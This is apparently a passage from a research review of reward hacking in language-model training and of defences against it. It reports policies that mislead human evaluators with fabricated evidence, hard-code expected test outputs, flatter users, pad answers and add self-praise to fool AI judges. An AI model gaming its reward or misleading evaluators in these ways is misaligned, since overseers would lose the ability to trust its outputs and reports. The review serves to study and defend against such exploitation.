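|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Questions, reward model trained on human ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

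Wen and colleagues compared only cases where both the untrained and the trained model were wrong, so the rise did not come from the trained model attempting different questions. Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain it either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments contained more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

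The human evaluators had not supplied the training reward, so the exploits transferred from an automatic evaluator to people. This is easy to explain in the programming task, because Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward to mimic people in a pilot study, who relied on a few simple tests. The correlation between the reward's verdicts and people's was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

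Later work casts doubt on how far the question-answering result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The policy saw only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. As a result, the policy could rarely work out the right answer, the reward model could not recognise one, and training could reward little besides persuasiveness.

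Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so they concluded that reward hacking had disappeared. That test is too narrow, because a policy would also pass it if its arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat.

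The original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators often lack the full context. The experiment is therefore informative about evaluators who cannot check an answer, but weaker evidence about those who can. The programming result is less affected, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. A useful next step would be to have people judge the corrected question-answering model, because it still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and those errors might still be more convincing than the ones it made before training.

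## Does training the evaluator against an adversary close its blind spots?

Adding more judges helps little when they all accept the same errors. Developers can instead train a model to search for outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts, then train the evaluator to reject them. In experiments, this removes much of the exploitation that the search uncovers. But the search only finds outputs that may be bad, so a separate check has to determine which ones are, and the evaluator learns any mistakes that check makes.

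### The game as a formula

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) treats the reward model r and the policy π as opponents in the game

min over r, max over π of [average r(x, y) over the policy's answers − average r(x, y) over golden answers],

where the golden answers are reference answers that developers collect in advance. Training the policy increases this difference by moving towards answers with higher scores. Training the reward model reduces it by lowering the scores of the policy's answers and raising those of the golden ones. The game is zero-sum, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

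To do well, the evaluator now has to score the policy's bad answers lower than the golden ones, so matching lenient labels is no longer enough.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, produces fake images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. For a given generator, the best discriminator assigns an image x the probability

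p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

of being real. This equals 1/2 everywhere once the fakes follow the same distribution as the real images. The label "fake" is always correct, because the system knows where each image came from. That is enough for a GAN, whose purpose is imitation. But developers want a language model to give good answers, and the fact that the policy wrote an answer is only indirect evidence that the answer is bad.

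### When every answer from the policy counts as worse

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses origin as the label all the same. Its two steps alternate, with one pass through the data for each:

1. The policy stays fixed and answers each prompt. The reward model trains to score the golden answer above the policy's, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It also keeps training on the original human comparisons.
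2. The reward model stays fixed, and the policy trains to raise its score under a KL penalty.

Nobody reads the new answers, and the paper presents this as the method's advantage because the reward model adapts to the policy without further annotation. In experiments with Alpaca and LLaMA-2 as base models, using human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, the paper reports that both the policy and the reward model improved on standard methods that used the same amount of human preference data.

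The rule that the golden answer is better will usually be right while the policy is weak. It could even remove an error that labellers miss. In the invented example with answers A, B and C, the labellers missed a flaw in C and slightly preferred it to A, which was correct. If every golden answer were correct, C would lose each of its new comparisons. Its score would then fall, as long as the reward model could tell C from A and the old human comparisons didn't outweigh the new ones.

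The rule fails once the policy is good, because it always marks the policy's answer as worse than the golden answer. Suppose the policy is right on 95% of prompts, the golden answers are right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of the two answers is right in 14% of pairs, and in about two-thirds of those it is the policy's. When both answers are right, the reward model can learn only incidental differences, such as length or phrasing. The game therefore pulls the policy towards the golden answers, including their mistakes.

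### A hacker, an auditor and a frozen reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective rule. It leaves the reward model unchanged and trains two other models. The Hacker is a copy of the starting policy, trained to exploit the reward model. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine.

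The Hacker's reward is r + λ log A, with a KL penalty. The λ log A term is close to zero when the Auditor rates an answer as genuine, and strongly negative when it rates the answer as an exploit. The Hacker therefore learns to write answers that score highly and escape detection.

The Auditor's examples of genuine answers are those that people preferred in the original data, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against measures specific to each task. For its examples of exploits, they filter the Hacker's answers with the score

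S = (1 − C) · G.

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, relative to the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, in the activations, with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, and is 1 when the two coincide. An answer therefore counts as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer but differs from the rejected one in a different direction than the preferred answer does.

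Afterwards, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward r · A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability that an answer is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. Among high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This works only if rewards are positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a number below 1 would raise it.

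The experiments tested the method on three kinds of exploitation: giving in to users who dispute a correct answer (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length (tokens) | Programs that game the tests | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
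| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

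The Auditor removed most of the exploitation that reinforcement learning had added and barely reduced helpfulness. Programs still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning, so the Auditor did not close the blind spot. GPT-4 labeled which programs gamed the tests, so the table omits any trick that GPT-4 missed.

Adv-RM, an earlier adversarial method, searches for answers on which reward models disagree and retrains on them. Beigi and colleagues attribute its weaker results to biases that its reward models share because of their training data. When the models all make the same error, they agree, so the search cannot find the error and a vote among the models cannot remove it.

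The paper's explanation for the Auditor's lead over the retrained reward model is less convincing. The paper describes retraining as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, and the Auditor as continuous protection. But the Auditor is also frozen while the new policy trains, so both evaluators are fixed. The advantage may instead come from the activations the Auditor reads, from its repeated training against the Hacker, or from multiplying the reward rather than changing the scores. To separate these explanations, researchers could retrain the reward model against the Hacker for as many rounds as the Auditor was trained.

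Beigi and colleagues also trained an Auditor that treated all of the Hacker's answers as exploits, without filtering them, much as *Adversarial Preference Optimization* treats every answer from the policy as worse. The resulting policy gamed the tests 27.9% of the time, versus 18.4% with the filter. With labels verified by task-specific measures, the rate was 19.8%, so the filter did as well as checked labels on this task.

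Human preferences are still the filter's standard, so the Auditor would learn to let answers like C through. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not catch failures that come from the preference data. The filter could also penalise an answer that is better than the preferred one but in an unfamiliar way.

### A critic whose claims get checked

In the third method, the adversary attacks the policy's outputs instead of the evaluator, and an outside check settles each dispute. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the fact that an output is correct only if it meets every requirement. A program, for instance, must handle every possible input. Checking everything is impossible, so they train a critic to propose the check that the output is most likely to fail. The game is

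max over π, min over the critic of [average R(x, y, c)],

where c is a check that the critic proposes, and R is 1 if output y passes it and 0 if not. With a perfect critic, an output earns 1 only if it has no fault.

One of their tasks was to write short biographies. Training went as follows:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of a person.
2. For each one, the critic names the sentence it rates most likely to be wrong and states the false claim in a few words.
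3. A validator confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence. Without this step, the critic could earn rewards by inventing errors.
4. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
5. The policy trains to prefer biographies that survive the check to those that fail. The critic trains to prefer claims that turn out to be real errors.

In one example, the policy wrote that the scholar Amina Wadud was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The untrained critic wrongly disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, the critic objected that the prayer had taken place in a church hall.

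Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, using 120 people for training and 50 others for testing. Training with the critic raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checks every fact and 72.3% for a fixed reward model. It required about 77,000 checks by the validator, compared with 439,000 when the validator checked every fact. However, FactScore was both the validator during training and the tool that measured the results. If it wrongly accepts some kind of claim, training would reward that claim and the test would count it as correct.

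The comparisons with Qwen3-4B show how much each part contributed:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic with random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the policy and the critic still competed, but the biographies got slightly worse. This counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial competition could be used instead of outside preference data to keep a loop from settling on shared shortcuts. A closer test would use the critic's own verdicts as labels, since those are at least better than random.

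The case for training the critic is weaker on this task. With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the policy's facts were correct. Wu and colleagues object that the policy achieved this by stating fewer facts. That is true, but it also made fewer errors, so which result is better depends on what a reader wants from a biography. Biographies soon passed 81% of the frozen critic's checks, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's, which is a clearer sign of exploitation.

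The second task was programming. The critic proposed a test input, and the validator ran both the policy's program and a reference solution on it and compared the outputs. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy went from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of only two problems between the critics. Averaged over nine benchmark scores, the full method raised the same model from 55.1 to 56.6, while using a tenth as many problems and far fewer test runs than training on the dataset's existing tests, which reached 55.9.

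The reference solutions were not independent of the policy. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote them, and in one of the two experiments Wu and colleagues also trained that model. They kept only solutions that passed the dataset's tests, which GPT-4o wrote and which contain mistakes. If the reference and the policy's program handle an unusual input in the same wrong way, their outputs match and the error goes undetected. To check this, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with reference solutions from GPT-4o, and the average was almost unchanged at 56.5. Errors shared by the policy and its reference seem to have mattered little, though both sets of solutions had to pass the same tests.

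### Faults that the adversary does not find

Even with a perfect validator, the critic can miss errors. The policy's true success depends on its result on the worst possible check, but its reward is its average result on the checks the critic proposes, which can't be lower than the worst result. The reward therefore overstates correctness by an amount that depends on how often the critic misses a fault. If the critic never proposes a certain kind of check, training doesn't discourage the errors that only that kind of check would catch.

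In the biography experiments, the critic and the policy started from the same model, and the critic was instructed to rely on its existing knowledge, so it may not challenge a false claim that both models treat as true. The validator could have checked such a claim against Wikipedia, but it checks only what the critic proposes. A critic from an unrelated model, or one that picks some claims at random, would send some of these errors to the validator.

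The Auditor experiments show that training against one kind of exploit gives limited protection against a very different kind. Beigi and colleagues measured transfer with the AUC, the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Auditors trained on sycophancy recognised padding fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between either of these and test gaming. With an Auditor trained only on sycophancy, the policy still gamed the tests 48.2% of the time, compared with 61.3% without any Auditor and 19.6% with one trained on test gaming.

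An adversary may also find one successful attack and repeat it. GANs have a similar problem, called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) addresses it in a game where the adversary writes prompts that draw bad answers from the policy. The objective is

max over the policy, min over the adversary of [average r(x, y) − D(x)],

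where D(x) rewards the adversary for varied prompts. Without D, the adversary could settle on the single prompt that works best. But the reward model r stays fixed in this game, so greater variety exposes more of the policy's weaknesses and does nothing to correct r. It would also reward an adversary for finding good answers that r scores too low.

### When the game goes in circles

A zero-sum game removes the incentive to settle on a shared error, but it may not converge. Suppose a reward model's only input is the length of an answer, which it multiplies by w to get a score. Let d be the average length of the policy's answers minus that of the golden answers. The objective of *Adversarial Preference Optimization* then reduces to w · d.

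While w is positive, the policy writes longer answers. Once they are longer than the golden ones, the reward model lowers w until the lengths match again. By then w is negative, so the policy keeps shortening its answers and they become shorter than the golden ones. If both sides update simultaneously with a small step size η, each step multiplies the squared distance from the balance point (w = 0, d = 0) by 1 + η², so the swings grow. If they take turns, the swings stay bounded but don't die out. A KL penalty damps the swings by pulling the policy back towards its starting point.

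GANs can behave the same way. A later version, the Wasserstein GAN, trains more stably because it limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses a similar objective but doesn't limit the reward model in this way. It relies instead on the KL penalty, the old human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss.

Beigi and colleagues used two other remedies. The Hacker trained against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor, so it could not adapt to every small change in the Auditor. The Auditor also kept training on up to 1,000 of the Hacker's earlier answers that it had failed to detect, so it was less likely to lose its ability to detect old exploits. When they cut this limit to 250 answers, the final policy's rate of test gaming rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. Raising the limit to 2,000 made almost no difference.

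A proposal called an oversight league takes this idea further. It borrows from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, which trained against a whole league of earlier and specialised opponents. In an oversight league, the policy and the evaluator each train against the other's latest version and a mixture of its past versions. The evaluator also gets several kinds of training that the policy does not:

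- It trains against simulated future versions of the policy, so that it avoids changes that the policy could quickly exploit.
- It trains on examples with tiny alterations chosen to cause as large an error as possible.
- An optimiser changes an input without restriction until the evaluator gives it the highest possible score, and the result becomes an example of something bad. The proposal calls this contrastive dreaming.

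The aim is to keep the evaluator permanently ahead of the policy. The proposal included no experiment, and Beigi and colleagues tested only one part of it, a store of old answers, on a small scale. Contrastive dreaming also repeats the assumption that whatever scores highest is bad, which is reasonable while the evaluator is easy to exploit but wrong once the policy's highest-scoring outputs are good. The good examples come from a fixed human set, and many different evaluators could accept all of those examples and reject every exploit found so far. Competition alone gives no reason to expect that training will produce the evaluator that matches what people want.

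### What a verifier can guarantee when it always learns the truth

The theoretical best case is a verifier that learns the right answer after every verdict. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study a verifier that reads a chain of reasoning and must find the first faulty step, if there is one. They distinguish soundness mistakes, in which the verifier accepts a faulty step, from completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a correct one. The guarantee has three conditions:

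- The correctness of a step depends only on the problem and the steps before it.
- After each verdict, an oracle, such as a human expert, reveals where the first fault is or that there is none.
- The set H of candidate verifiers contains one that always agrees with the oracle.

The theorem then assigns a number m to each combination of a set H and a limit k on soundness mistakes. Some learning algorithm makes at most k soundness mistakes and at most m mistakes in total, and no deterministic algorithm within the limit k can guarantee a smaller total. For some infinite sets H, m is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

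Suppose there are 1,000 candidate verifiers, and the system judges each step by a majority vote of those that have never been wrong. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the system makes at most nine mistakes. If it must never accept a faulty step, it has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would. A mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so the system could make 999 mistakes. Under Balcan and colleagues' formula for finite sets, allowing the system to accept one faulty step lowers the limit to 44 mistakes in total, and allowing two lowers it to 18.

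These limits hold for any sequence of reasoning, even if a policy writes every step to exploit the verifier. The oracle also labels steps that the verifier rejected, so the verifier can learn when it has been too strict, which an evaluator in an ordinary loop rarely can.

Balcan and colleagues also show that such a verifier can greatly improve a weak generator. The generator's weights stay fixed, though its next attempt may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. They require that, on most problems, the generator has at least a probability α of producing a correct next step after any correct beginning. A group of generators also qualifies if at least one of them meets this requirement at each step. With α = 0.3 and ten steps, a generator at that minimum would complete the chain correctly about six times in a million. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 tries at each step, it would succeed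 about 99% of the time. The theorem shows that a verifier can learn to approach this result from a limited number of problems and calls to the oracle.

They also prove that the verifier may need labels on the situations its own verdicts create. A verifier that learns only by watching an expert verifier work with the generator might later reject a correct step that the expert would have accepted. The generator then tries something else, which may contain a kind of error that never came up while the expert was verifying. In the worst case, this makes soundness mistakes more frequent by a factor that grows with the complexity of H.

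In some settings, a small set of correct solutions to each problem can replace the expert, which would make the oracle easier to provide. But the labels must be correct. In the example with 1,000 candidates, one wrong label would permanently eliminate the correct verifier, and the limit of nine mistakes would no longer hold.

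## What outside evidence keeps an evaluator tied to the task, and how much is enough?

Developers usually have outside evidence for only some outputs, or for only some properties of each output. Small amounts have worked when the evidence covered the same kind of task as the rest of the training and the policy could not tell which outputs would be checked against it. The evidence's weight in the reward can matter as much as the number of labels.

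Suppose outside evidence covers a share p of the outputs, and the policy uses an exploit equally often on all of them. The exploit gains g in reward where only the evaluator scores the output, and loses L where the outside evidence exposes it. Training then favours the exploit unless

p · L > (1 − p) · g.

A rare check can therefore be enough if being caught costs much more than the exploit gains.

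### Known answers on a few prompts

Rentschler and Roberts found in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) that known answers on as few as 1% of the training problems can prevent most of a collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with the model's current weights as its own judge, so the judge changed whenever the policy did. After each solution, they asked the judge whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

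In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when a program checked the answers against the true ones. But when they kept training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with stock claims that the answer had to be right, and some repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the rewards from four different judges smoothed the curve but did not prevent the collapse.

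Developers can keep known answers out of the reward and use them to stop training when accuracy on a labelled validation set begins to fall. *DUET* (2026), which updates a solver and a grader together, uses its labelled set only to choose a checkpoint and decide when to stop. This avoids deploying a collapsed model, but the model would still exploit the judge if training continued.

Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. The judge still gave the verdict, but on those problems it only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when the judge had true answers for 10% of the problems, and slipped slightly when it had them for 1%. At their batch size of 96 prompts, 1% is about one known answer per update.

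They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. Another explanation is that the form of the reward made getting caught very expensive. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| | Correct solution | Convincing wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the true answer | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Judge with the true answer | 0.99 | 0.001 |

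If the reward were the probability itself, the wrong solution would gain 0.04 on most problems and lose 0.989 on the few with a known answer. It would raise the average reward until known answers covered about 4% of the problems. With the logarithm, the gain is still about 0.04 but the loss is 6.9, so known answers for 0.6% of the problems are enough. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would remove much of the logarithm's effect. Rentschler and Roberts left that step out, so developers who use a different reward may need known answers for more than 1% of the problems.

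The experiment used one small model on grade-school problems with whole-number answers. The problems with known answers were the same kind as the others, and the true answer appeared only in the judge's prompt, so the policy could not tell which problems the judge had answers for. In practice, developers may have known answers for arithmetic but none for legal advice. A policy can easily tell these tasks apart, so it could become accurate on arithmetic but merely convincing on legal advice.

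Adding a judge's score to the reward can lower accuracy even when every problem has a known answer. In a separate experiment on reading comprehension, Rentschler and Roberts gave equal weight to an exact-match reward and a judge's verdict on whether the text supported the answer. Average accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 62.1% for the exact-match reward alone, and on one of the eight datasets it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. But the model stuck to the text more often on another test, where the text contradicted common knowledge (70.4% against 61.8%).

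A reference also helps only if the judge can use it. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write mathematical proofs, found that adding a reference proof to the marking scheme made the grader slightly less accurate. Accuracy was measured against reference grades, which on one of the two benchmarks came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the loss may partly be disagreement between models. Still, comparing two proofs is harder than checking whether two whole numbers match, because correct proofs can look nothing alike.

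### A rule check for part of the output

When a task has no single right answer, a program may still be able to check part of the output. Hong and colleagues used such checks to retrain the evaluator in *Cooper*, but developers can also add them directly to the reward.

The Qwen Team trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. An AI judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The model learned to add self-praise to its predictions, stating that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt.

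The team used three countermeasures. Some of the training data came with a program that marked each prediction pass or fail. The judge's instructions required an exact match for content that the command fully determines, such as the text of a file, so self-praise there earned no reward. The software sent the judge only the predicted output, without the policy's reasoning.

The team calls the rule check a stable anchor, but it may have had little influence on the combined score. The judge's score was five times the average rating, so it ranged from 5 to 25, and the check was worth 0 or 25. The team combined the two at a ratio of nine to one. If that ratio is a weighting, failing the check lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, while self-praise that raises every rating by one point adds 4.5. Such self-praise would then raise the combined score even if it made every response fail the check.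 The other two countermeasures may therefore have provided much of the protection against the exploit, and removing them one at a time would show how much.

The team also tried using the real output more directly, by showing the judge what the environment had returned and asking which of two predictions was closer. This did not work better. Training converged slowly because the reward was only 0 or 1 and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. So a reward can be tied to the task by independent evidence and still be a weak training signal.

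### Choosing an evaluator with ten reference items

Developers can also use outside evidence to choose the evaluator. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a metric by searching over combinations of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as a crash or an uncited claim. The policy was Claude Opus 4.7 with fixed weights and a changing library of written instructions, called skills. They used the metric to decide which of the policy's attempts had failed.

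The only labels available to the search came from ten items, five clear failures and five good outputs, which a model had labelled by comparing them with reference solutions. The search kept the metric with the highest value of

A · Bʷ − λC,

where A is the metric's agreement with the ten labels, B its agreement with the majority of the detectors on unlabelled outputs, and C its size. The constants w and λ are small. B discourages erratic metrics but adds no outside evidence, because the detectors may all miss the same fault.

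Zhang and colleagues then removed the rules that tied the search to the labels, including one that excluded any metric with no usable verdict on the ten items. On a report-writing task, the metric collapsed in all three runs and passed 94% to 100% of the policy's attempts.

Ten labeled items are enough to expose a metric that passes everything, since it agrees with only five of the labels. But they are too few to tell a mediocre metric from a good one. A metric that is right on 80% of outputs has an 11% chance of agreeing with all ten labels, so a search through many such metrics will probably find several that do.

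Across three tasks, the policy improved 88% to 110% as much with the evolved metric as it did when true tests or the best available rubric graded its attempts. These gains are little evidence that the metric was accurate. On database queries, it agreed with the true results only 50% of the time, no better than chance, and runs with a collapsed metric improved as much as the others. Zhang and colleagues explain that practice improved the skills anyway and that error messages from failed attempts were useful even when the verdicts were unreliable. The ten items kept the metric from collapsing, but the policy's improvement did not depend on them.

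The report-writing task also shows how much people contributed outside the loop. The rubric rewarded reports for tagging their evidence, and some skills made the policy write a tag instead of the number the tag was supposed to support. At the peak, about 30% of tags had no number. The problem was exposed when a separate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs it decided. Adding one detector and revising the feedback cut the empty tags to about 1%.

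The judge still preferred the original reports because it objected to the tags, which the task required. After Zhang and colleagues added the required format to its instructions, it preferred the repaired reports in 77% of decided pairs. The judge had found a real exploit but could not recognise the repair until someone who knew the task corrected its instructions. Since the judge came from the same model family as the policy, it may also have missed errors that the two share.

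### Preferences that keep training the judge

For open-ended tasks, the usual outside evidence is a set of preferences. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used preferences to train a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both policy and judge. Each training batch contained problems with known answers, groups of answers with a known preference order, and open-ended instructions. For the open-ended instructions, the model wrote several answers and scored them itself, and those scores became the rewards.

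For the groups with a known order, the model scored the answers and received Kendall's τ as its reward:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Four answers make six pairs, so getting one pair wrong gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both tasks change the same weights, so the preferences keep correcting the judge while the judge's scores train the policy.

The combined model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for a separately trained reward model. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, it scored 44.84, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained against that reward model. These comparisons measure the effect of merging the two roles but don't isolate the effect of the preferences, because the separate reward model was also trained to judge answers.

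Lu and colleagues argue that without outside preferences, a model may exploit weaknesses in its own scoring instead of improving. They also report that a balanced mixture of data was essential in their ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time. Zhou's runs without outside labels failed in this way, but they used a different task and algorithm, so we cannot attribute the difference between the two studies' results to the preferences alone.

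The evidence's independence depends on who ranked the answers. Lu and colleagues emphasise human annotation, but their method also accepts rankings from AI models, which may share the policy's errors. Human rankings pass on any error that people share. The preferences also cover a fixed set of answers, so they go out of date as the policy changes.

### Checking the same proof many times

If experts can label only a small share of the outputs, developers can try to get more use from those labels with more computation. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs, where a final answer is not enough. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier then learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score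 and the expert's.

The verifier could still earn that reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while describing a fault that wasn't there. Experts therefore also scored some of the verifier's analyses. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned from these scores to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the predicted score.

As the proof generator improved, its errors became subtler and expert labelling took longer. Shao and colleagues then labelled new proofs automatically:

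1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up in any analysis, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

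In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

The procedure works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. The resulting label can train the verifier to find in one attempt what previously took many. The meta-verifier makes this practical, because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

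If a proof's only fault is one the verifier never notices, all n analyses miss it, no matter how large n is, and step 4 labels the proof correct. The same happens if the analyses report the fault but the meta-verifier always rejects those reports. The verifier then trains on the wrong label, and the generator earns full reward for the flawed proof. If 5% of flawed proofs contain only faults of this kind, at least 5% of flawed proofs get a perfect score, however much computation the developers add.

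The experts in step 5 do not close this gap, because they see only proofs on which the models disagree, and a fault that every analysis misses causes no disagreement. Wu and colleagues' validator had a similar limit, since it checked only the claims that the critic challenged. Sending the experts a random sample of the proofs labelled correct would give them a chance to find such faults. The last two rounds used no experts, so the doubtful proofs must have been discarded too.

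Their training makes the generator and verifier more likely to miss the same faults. In each round, the generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify.

The final results suggest that such faults were not common in the best proofs. Experts who graded the highest-scoring proofs found full solutions to 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. This is strong outside evidence, but it covers a few dozen problems at most, and only proofs selected through a long search with up to 64 analyses each, so it does not measure the error rate of the training labels.

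### Answering before judging

A judge can gain some independence from the policy by solving the problem itself, but telling it to do so may not be enough. After the policy had trained on its own verdicts, Zhou's judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers in a 128-question sample. When Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%.

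The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write its own answer first and the system accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The policy's answer stayed in the judge's prompt. A Llama judge accepted 3.5% under the same rule. Hiding the policy's answer gave about the same result. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a judge that sees an answer first is drawn towards it. But the new procedure also replaced the judge's opinion with an exact comparison. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the judge write its own answer first and then score the policy's answer without the exact comparison.

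The exact comparison leads to a simple bound. If the judge reaches its own answer without using the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. That cannot happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy.

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is about 7%. The observed 1.2% is well below that ceiling because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ. The 71.9% is so far above it that the judge cannot have been comparing the policy's answers with its own independent solutions, whatever its instructions.

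The solving accuracy in the bound has to be the judge's accuracy on problems that the policy gets wrong. This barely matters in Zhou's experiment, because the policy was wrong on about 80% of the problems. Even if all of the judge's errors fell on those, the bound would be only 9% of wrong answers accepted. It matters much more if, for example, the policy is right on 90% of problems and the judge on 93%. If the judge's errors all fall within the policy's 10%, the judge is wrong on 70% of those problems and could accept up to 70% of the wrong answers under the bound. This is why Zhou's result depends on the judge and the policy making largely independent errors.

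In Zhou's experiment, the judge and the policy had few errors in common because only the judge could work through the problems. If the policy reasoned as fully as the judge and came from the same model, the judge's answer would be much like another sample from the policy. The reward would then resemble the agreement reward that Hwang and Hwang studied, which favours the most common answer whether or not it is correct. Having the judge answer first protects against persuasive writing, but not against a mistake that both models make independently.

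The method also worked as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds. The new reward prevented the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. The solving judge in those runs could use up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so the extra room for reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

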